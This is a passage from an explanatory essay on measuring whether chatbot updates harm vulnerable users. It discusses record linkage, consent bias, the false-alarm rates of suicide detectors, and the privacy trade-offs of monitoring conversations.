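The company would never learn who had been in hospital, and the health service would never see a conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends similar precautions, including separate storage of identifiers and secure research environments. This separation would also prevent researchers from reading a conversation to see why an admission followed, unless the patient donated it too.

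Recruiting enough users is also difficult. Detecting a rise in admissions from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users takes about 470,000 people across both versions. If one in ten agrees to take part, the company has to invite 4.7 million, all living where the records can be matched. Danish law lets approved researchers use health registers without asking each patient, which would make it much easier to get the health data there. But using the chatbot data would still need a legal basis, and a national register of who confides in a chatbot would alarm many people.

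### Who says yes

People who agree to be followed may differ from those who refuse. Suppose one user in ten is vulnerable, perhaps because of an illness or a recent loss. The old version of a chatbot harms 2 per cent of vulnerable users and the new one harms 6 per cent, while both harm 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Suppose, too, that vulnerable people are warier of being watched, so 10 per cent of them agree to take part, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

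| Harmed users per 10,000 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Among all users | 29 | 69 |
| Among those who agree to take part | 17 | 31 |
| Among those still answering at the end, if half of those harmed by the new version drop out | 17 | 16 |

When users refuse to be followed, more than half of the harm in the new version goes unseen, and the measured gap between the versions shrinks to about a third of its true size. The new version still looks worse, because people decided whether to join before the company assigned them a version. A company should therefore always ask for consent before randomising. Uneven dropout after assignment makes the worse version look marginally better.

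The bias need not run in this direction. In 2009 Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that had asked patients for permission to use their medical records, and found that patients who agreed differed from those who refused, but not in a consistent way. Chatbot users who feel wronged may be especially willing to take part, and recruiting through a support group would bring in many of them. A company could check for bias by comparing its panel with aggregate summaries of all users' conversations. If distress is half as common in the panel as among all users, the panel is missing people the study needs to include.

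Researchers would do better to ask for consent while users are well, and to let them name a relative to contact if they stop answering. Asking again when a user becomes ill does not solve the problem, because the illness may affect the answer. The man who believed he had finished the first level of enlightenment might have agreed to anything that brought scientists to study him, or refused because he thought doctors were against him.

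### Whether companies should watch more closely

Some people think this caution is misplaced when lives are at stake. Companies already search conversations for fraud and abuse, and the families of people who died may reasonably ask why a firm that can detect a network of spam accounts could not notice months of escalating paranoia. These critics think companies invoke privacy selectively. OpenAI already allows authorised staff to read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models, so to these critics, reading some chats to prevent a death seems a small addition.

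The opposite view is that monitoring people in distress harms them. Someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide may do so because no human will read it. Monitoring would also flag many people by mistake. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a detector that was right 99 per cent of the time, both for users with such signs and for those without, would correctly flag about 1,485 people per million users and wrongly flag 9,985, so 87 per cent of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm might expose someone, such as a novelist writing about suicide, to a stranger's scrutiny or a police visit.

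Experimental evidence suggests that people hold back when they doubt their privacy. In 1997 Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high-school pupils. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47 per cent were willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39 per cent without the promise, and the share willing to return rose from 53 to 67 per cent. The appointment was imaginary and the listeners were all teenagers, which limits how far the result applies to chatbot users, though many of them are teenagers too. Tamkin and colleagues worried that even Clio, a tool designed to analyse chatbot use while preserving privacy, might seem invasive and erode trust.

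If people in trouble stop confiding in a chatbot because they know it is monitored, this would harm them and also distort the evidence. The company's classifiers would find less distress, and the company may conclude that an update has helped.

In August 2025 OpenAI said its human reviewers might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month Altman said the company would treat users under 18 differently and would try to contact the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts.

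Much of the dispute over monitoring conversations is about intervention, which requires the company to know who the person is. A company can compare two versions of a model without knowing who the users are, by counting the flagged conversations on each and discarding the identities. It can then withdraw the worse update without contacting anyone. The objections to monitoring are much weaker against such a count, though users should still know about it and be able to refuse. The objections are strong again when the company wants to know what happened to each person, because it then has to keep track of who that person is for as long as the harm takes to appear.
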